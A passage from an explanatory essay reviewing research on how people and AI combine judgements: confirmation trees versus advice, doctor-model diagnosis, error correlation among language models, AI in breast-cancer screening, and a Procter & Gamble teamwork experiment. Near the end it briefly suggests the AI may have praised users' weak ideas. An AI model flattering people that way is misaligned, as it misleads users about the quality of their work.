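If the AI is far more accurate than the people, advice can do better than a tree as long as people are willing to follow it. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51 percent of the time, and the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Someone who always copied the AI would score 87 percent without being able to tell when it was wrong. A tree combining the AI with two people who were each right 51 percent of the time would score only about 70 percent, even with independent errors, because the tiebreaker would be guessing. By contrast,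 people and the AI were each right more than 80 percent of the time about the sentiment of book reviews. The tiebreaker would be accurate there, so advice could have matched the tree only if people had become much better at telling when the AI was wrong.

The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would perform better in 37 of 41 comparisons. *H* and *F* come from the same data as the results they predict, which makes this accuracy less impressive, but it still suggests that the formula's simplifying assumptions rarely change which procedure performs better.

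Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw AI explanations, which might be expected to improve discrimination. They report that the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, all on the hotel reviews. But in three of the 11, people saw only highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews, and not the AI's answer. The tree had its largest leads in these three conditions, which are hardly a fair test of advice. In the other 13 comparisons, the tree was clearly ahead only once, with dermatologists, and clearly behind twice. It was furthest behind, by 6 points, when people saw the AI's answer along with its accuracy. The count of 11 out of 16 therefore greatly overstates the case for the tree over explained advice.

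### One person or two

Some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgements separate, because the tree includes a second person to break ties, while the advised person works alone. A tiebreaker was needed in 20 percent of cases for expert endoscopists and 49 percent for hotel reviews. (The paper's results section gives 22 percent as the minimum, but its table has 20.)

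A fairer comparison would give Marta the AI's advice and call Ivo only if she still disagreed with it. Suppose Marta accepts advice at the measured rates and Ivo, who sees no advice, breaks the remaining ties as accurately as the tiebreakers did. They would be right 80.7 percent of the time and need Ivo in 27 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent and 38 percent for the tree. The real result could differ, because the cases where Marta still disagrees with the AI may be unusual. Still, the recorded data can't show that separation is better than advice when both procedures include a second person.

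Also, no one in these datasets worked in a tree. The tiebreakers did an ordinary task alone, without knowing that their answers would settle a disagreement. In a hospital, Ivo would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might try to guess which answer was the AI's. Marta might take less care if she knew that someone else would look at the difficult moles. A live experiment could measure both effects.

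The tree's results depend heavily on who the second person is. In the six datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the tree helped the least accurate third most. They did 8 points better with it than with advice, compared with 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But when the second person came from the least accurate third, people at every level did 1 to 3 points worse with the tree than with advice.

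Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers. The tree follows the majority of three judgements, so the order of the two people affects how much work each of them does but not the tree's accuracy. If a junior doctor is right 60 percent of the time, a senior 85 percent and the AI 80 percent, all with independent errors, the tree is right 85.4 percent of the time in either order, slightly more often than the senior alone. When the junior goes first, the senior sees only 44 of every 100 cases.

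### Doctors and language models making diagnoses

The tree works only for questions with two possible answers, but a patient with a fever and a rash could have any of hundreds of diseases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended the approach to such open questions. They used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on one another's cases. Some 3,669 doctors had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. Zöller and colleagues also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses.

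To combine the lists, software first matched different names for the same disease using a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then received points from every list it was on, equal to the source's full weight if it came first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. All doctors had the same weight, and each model had its own, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases. For example, if two doctors each had a weight of 1 and a model had a weight of 1.2, a diagnosis that all three ranked first would receive 3.2 points.

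| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Doctor B | Pulmonary embolism | Heart failure |
| Model | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |

Pulmonary embolism gets 0.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.1 points, heart failure 1.7 and pneumonia 1. Embolism therefore comes first on the combined list, although only one of the three ranked it first.

Combining any model's list of diagnoses with one doctor's list was more accurate than using the model alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding a model also improved the accuracy of groups of doctors, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. Depending on the model, its list omitted the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases. An individual doctor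 had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, most often in first place, and groups of five doctors had listed it in 55 to 65 percent of them.

The models' answers were more similar to one another than to the doctors' answers, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a doctor to supply what the first had missed. The open format also helped, as it did in the quiz tournaments, because wrong answers rarely match.

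These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from adding doctors, so the benefit may be smaller with current models. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in practice, because the platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value and may leave out very common and very rare ones. Someone also still has to make a decision from the combined list. Zöller and colleagues propose testing whether it helps to give the list to a doctor as a recommendation, but the doctor would then again have to decide how far to rely on advice.

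*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of something similar. Seventy clinicians and a customised GPT system assessed cases independently, then the system summarised where they agreed and disagreed and added comments. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave it second, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources. The trial offers no sign of complementarity, since the AI alone scored 90 percent, though this was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians working with it.

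### How often people and AI beat the better of the two

Complementarity has been uncommon. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

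Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of task and on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the task was to choose between set options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Combinations beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better.

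Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Some of the pattern would appear even if they weren't. With the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues measured, a person who is right 70 percent of the time, working with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, scores 4.6 points below the AI. If the two accuracies are swapped and the acceptance rates stay the same, the person scores 80.0 percent, no worse than alone.

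However, one experiment in the meta-analysis supports their explanation. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. The rates from Berger and colleagues would predict only 81 percent with the AI, so these people must have been much better at telling when it was right. On hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an equally accurate AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI.

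This meta-analysis provides little evidence on separate judgements combined by a rule, because in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their combinations were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes zero.

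Other researchers have questioned how general the negative result is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of the human or AI alone when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A doctor who never learns whether her diagnoses of moles were right has little chance of discovering where the AI is weak. However, these comparisons are between different studies, and the evidence for an overall benefit from feedback was tentative.

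A newer and larger analysis makes it unlikely that the problem was confined to older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis and all on generative AI. Again, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Combinations did better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

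AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model check more, which they acknowledge is not an independent test of accuracy. The close match with the 2024 result, for which people read the papers, is somewhat reassuring.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a mathematical account in which complementarity depends on whether people and AI can identify and correct each other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers found what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less likely to correct it. Even when people showed automation bias, the combination could still outperform both the people and the AI, provided that the two tended to make different errors. A tree might avoid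 the trap, because the doctors never see the AI's answer and so can't defer to it. But the doctors would still have to be right often enough about the moles the AI gets wrong for overruling it to be worthwhile.

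## Evidence from real use: forecasters, screening programmes and company teams

Researchers have tested the hybrid confirmation tree only on judgements that people made for other purposes, and most people in the group experiments made decisions that affected nobody. Other studies follow people doing something closer to their own work: forecasters on a public website, radiologists screening for breast cancer, and product developers at a large company. These studies are more realistic, but the AI's effects are often harder to identify.

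### Three models that count as little more than one

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability that something will happen by a given date. The site combines their estimates into a crowd forecast by taking a median that gives recent estimates more weight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro put 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the site to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a model gave an event a 70 percent chance, its error was −0.3 if the event happened and +0.7 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average.

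Suppose *n* advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* of one adviser's error variance, while averaging independent forecasts would leave 1 ÷ *n*. The *n* advisers are therefore worth this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the three models, the formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18, so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one. Spiro gives about 1.3, but the formula reaches that figure only with an unlimited number of such models (1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3).

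Forecast errors can be correlated simply because nobody can predict the outcome, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the models think almost identically. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of a coin landing heads at 30 or 70 percent, choosing at random for every toss. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The figure of 1.2 shows how little averaging the models helps, but not how far they share biases. Spiro compares 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human crowds in other research, but did not measure the correlation between Metaculus forecasters on these questions.

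The study is also a preprint by one author, and the models are now old. Spiro asked them in 2025 about questions settled from 2019 onwards, so they may have seen some of the answers in training. Leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the correlation (0.78).

Newer studies of other tasks also find that models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, where the right answer doesn't depend on chance. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme quantities. At a correlation of 0.65, all 15 models together are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

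In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best model's 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the majority's lower score to shared errors, though a vote that gives weak models equal weight can also score below the best model.

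The evidence is less clear on whether choosing models from different companies would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

Shared errors also occur in models other than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that forecast Covid-19 cases in the United States. The typical model was 13 percent better than a simple baseline, and the combined forecast was 34 percent better. Combining the models helped, but far less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

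### Did the crowd move towards the models?

Errors that models share can harm a crowd only if its members use the models' answers. Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasters had done so, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But it was also moving towards the eventual outcomes, and the models' answers, produced in 2025, may have reflected information about those outcomes. After controlling for the outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points for every 10 points that separated it from the models. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, so the study detected no influence.

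If the true influence was as small as that estimate, a study of this size had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Given the interval, the crowd probably did not move more than about 7 percent of the way towards the models' answers. However, those models did not exist in February 2023. Forecasters could consult only an early ChatGPT, which had been available for two months and might have given different answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters today.

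The crowd's median could also stay the same while the forecasters lose their independence. Suppose five forecasters say 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and all of them then adopt an AI's answer of 40. The median is still 40, but the crowd now has one opinion instead of five, and the AI may be wrong on the next question.

Spiro also suggests that the models may have learned their biases from people. On technology questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd and the models both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Across five topics, the crowd's and the models' biases correlated at 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 after it. But only 60 of the questions came after the launch, and the change could easily be due to chance. If Spiro is right, a model may just repeat a common human mistake when a forecaster uses it to check an opinion.

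### Where the AI enters breast screening

In many breast-screening programmes, people make decisions as a group. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), added AI to this procedure. It compared two groups of women. At least one of the two radiologists used AI to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and neither used it for the other 201,079. The AI came from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

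Vara's software tags the clearest cases as normal, and radiologists can see the tag before they open the images. If a radiologist clears a case that the AI rates as highly suspicious, a feature the company calls a safety net shows an alert and marks the area. The radiologist can reject the alert. If the radiologist accepts it, the case goes to the consensus conference, which can still clear the woman. The second radiologist sees the AI's output only if they have also chosen to use Vara's software.

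In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI determines how many radiologists read each examination. It scores examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists still decide whom to recall, but if a score is wrongly low, there is no second radiologist to catch what the first one misses. The procedure can therefore depend heavily on the AI even if no radiologist ever changes a judgement because of it.

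*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9 percent would have had only one reader, as would 55 percent of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers found by screening, but to almost the same share of interval cancers as before.

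A third arrangement is closer to separate judgements combined by a rule. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not see the AI's results. A high AI score sent a case to the consensus conference, as a radiologist could, even if both radiologists had cleared it, but the conference could overrule the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 9 percent.

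### More cancers found, but which ones?

This table compares the main results of PRAIM and MASAI.

| | PRAIM, with and without AI | MASAI, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7, 5.7 | 6.4, 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4, 38.3 | 22, 20 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | Not yet reported | 1.55, 1.76 |
| Radiologists' reading | Not compared | 44% less with AI |

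The MASAI recall rates, from *Augmentation or erosion?*, cover the first 80,033 participants; the other MASAI figures cover the whole trial. The fall in reading implies that radiologists read each examination about 1.12 times on average instead of twice, so only about 12 percent of women had two readers, yet MASAI found more cancers.

Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. In PRAIM, the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women consisted of 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, and 0.4 invasive cancers (interval −0.2 to 1.0). The AI may have found some cancers early enough to prevent worse ones, but Eisemann and colleagues need two or three more years of follow-up to know.

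*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the MASAI trial's two-year follow-up. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers per woman with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it only just did. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 with AI against 93 without, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

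The trial also found higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5 against 73.8 percent (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without:

- with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent
- without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4 percent. Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have shown up at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

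### What the radiologists did with the alerts

PRAIM's safety net resembles the procedure for measuring one person's reliance, since a radiologist judges the case first and only then sees the alert. The first judgement isn't entirely free of the AI's influence, because a radiologist can already see that the case has no "normal" tag. Still, Eisemann and colleagues could count what happened next:

- Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48 percent).
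- Of the accepted alerts, 541 led to a recall.
- Of those recalls, 204 led to a diagnosis of cancer.

The radiologists thus accepted 873 alerts that led to no diagnosis. But 536 of those cases ended without a recall, so only 337 women had further tests that found no cancer. The consensus conference could correct much of the apparent over-reliance by individual radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because the second radiologist might have sent some of those cases to the conference anyway.

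The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up has not yet shown how many of those women had cancer. If none did, the radiologists accepted every correct alert, and their RAIR was 100 percent. If cancer was as common among these women as among those whose alerts the radiologists accepted, about 219 had it. The RAIR would then be 48 percent, no better than if the radiologists had accepted alerts at random.

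Radiologists could also overrule a "normal" tag. In the AI group, the programme recalled 1,905 women despite the tag and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. Across all recalls in that group, about one in seven found a cancer. Whether overruling the tag was sensible depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable for each cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cases tagged as normal. The reading workload would have been 57 percent lower, and the programme would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than without AI, compared with the 17.6 percent more it actually found. The recall rate would have been 15 percent lower than without AI. But the AI alone would have cleared more than half of the women, and nobody could have overruled it.

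Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged cases, compared with 30 seconds on cases without a tag or an alert. They may have relied on the tag, or the images may simply have been easier to read. The software couldn't record reading times without AI, so PRAIM can't show which explanation is right.

### Choosing to use AI and being assigned to it

Radiologists in PRAIM chose case by case whether to use the AI, which complicates the comparison. Some used Vara's software to read the cases tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, so the AI group received a larger share of the easy cases. They switched because Vara's software at first lacked a useful zoom function and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same program.

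Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each case was to be read with AI, based on who the two radiologists were and whether the AI had tagged the case as normal. They gave the most weight to cases that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| | Before adjustment, with and without AI | After adjustment, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
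| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4, 6.0 | 6.7, 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5, 38.4 | 37.4, 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.5%, 15.6% | 17.9%, 14.9% |

The AI group's recall rate was 16 percent higher than the other group's before the adjustment and slightly lower after it. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and several other methods gave similar results, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment.

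The adjustment may also have missed smaller differences. It distinguished cases tagged as normal from all others, but not highly suspicious cases from unclear ones. Among the cases without a "normal" tag, 3.7 percent in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3 percent in the other group. Adjusting for who read each case may have removed this difference. If it didn't, some of the extra cancers were due to the mix of cases rather than the AI.

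MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women to the two procedures at random, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the procedures. But MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they had about risk, and the marks on the images all at once. It can't show whether the marks helped, whether radiologists read more carefully when they knew they were the only reader, or how often they gave up a correct judgement because of the AI. To find out, researchers would have to assign these features separately and record what radiologists thought before they saw the AI's output.

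Observational studies can reveal behaviour that a trial would hide. If radiologists in PRAIM had been told when to use the AI, the study would not have shown that some reserved it for easy cases, partly because the software had no zoom function. A hospital that buys the software will have similar radiologists, and their habits will affect how much the AI helps.

The Metaculus study had no random assignment. ChatGPT became available to all the forecasters at once, and Spiro had no record of who used it. The study could therefore only compare the periods before and after ChatGPT became available, and much else happened during those three months.

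### A colleague, an AI or both

Neither screening study can show whether an AI replaces what a colleague contributes, because neither varied the two separately. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did, at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In it, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the ideas without knowing how people had worked.

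| | Average quality, compared with people working alone without AI | Solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Working with a colleague raised average quality by 0.24 standard deviations for people without AI, but by only 0.02 for people with it. This suggests that the AI largely replaced the colleague's contribution to average quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of the AI's benefit to people working alone came from doing what a teammate would have done, though they call this estimate indicative.

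Even that may be too confident, because the difference between 0.24 and 0.02 is about 0.23, and the published standard errors imply a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.55. For people who already had the AI, the effect of adding a colleague could be anywhere from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.24. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a colleague is useless to someone who has AI, though it does show fairly clearly that AI helped people working alone.

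Pairs with AI produced the most solutions in the top tenth, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues see as a sign that people and AI work especially well together. But a pair uses two people's time to produce one solution. If two people had worked separately with AI, the chance of at least one solution reaching the top tenth would have been 1 − 0.923² = 14.8 percent, almost the same as for a pair. The company would have to recognise the better solution, but it would have a second one to consider.

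A colleague may be more useful than AI for choosing between ideas. Participants came up with five ideas and picked one to develop, so a random pick would be the best idea 20 percent of the time. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI. The AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average, because all their ideas were better from the start. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised weak ideas, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out themselves.

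The AI also supplied some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI also tended to produce either technical or commercial solutions, as if one person had prevailed, while pairs with AI produced more balanced ones.

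It is hard to say how far these people relied on the AI. Many kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final solution, while others kept none. But a person could keep every sentence after spending an hour questioning and correcting the AI, or keep none and still take the main idea from it. Nobody could count cases of over-reliance either, because the tasks had no single right answer.

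Some of the improvement may also have come from things other than better thinking. People with AI received an extra hour of training in how to use it, and their solutions averaged about 900 words, compared with about 400 for people without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that longer solutions did not receive higher ratings among people without AI, but that may not hold for solutions as long as those written with AI. The five initial ideas were already better before anyone wrote them up in full, which is stronger evidence that length does not explain all of the improvement.

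Most participants barely knew their partners and worked with them remotely for one day. Colleagues who have worked together for years may have a better sense of when to challenge each other, and may lose more if an AI takes over part of their conversation.

### Better ideas that are more alike

A company that collects hundreds of proposals also cares about how different they are. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the meaning of the final solutions, those written with AI were more similar to one another. The AI didn't reduce the spread in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas, but proposals of different quality can still be versions of the same idea. Doshi and Hauser had reported the same trade-off in 2024, with generative AI making individuals more creative but reducing the diversity of what they produced together.

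Everyone who used AI in the Procter & Gamble experiment had the same adviser, so each person could benefit from using it while the company got a less varied set of ideas, as in the models of shared advice. The experiment doesn't show how much this would hurt the company. It may lose very little if it wants one good idea for a new toothbrush. But if it wants 20 ideas to test because it can't predict which will sell, similar ideas are more likely to fail together.
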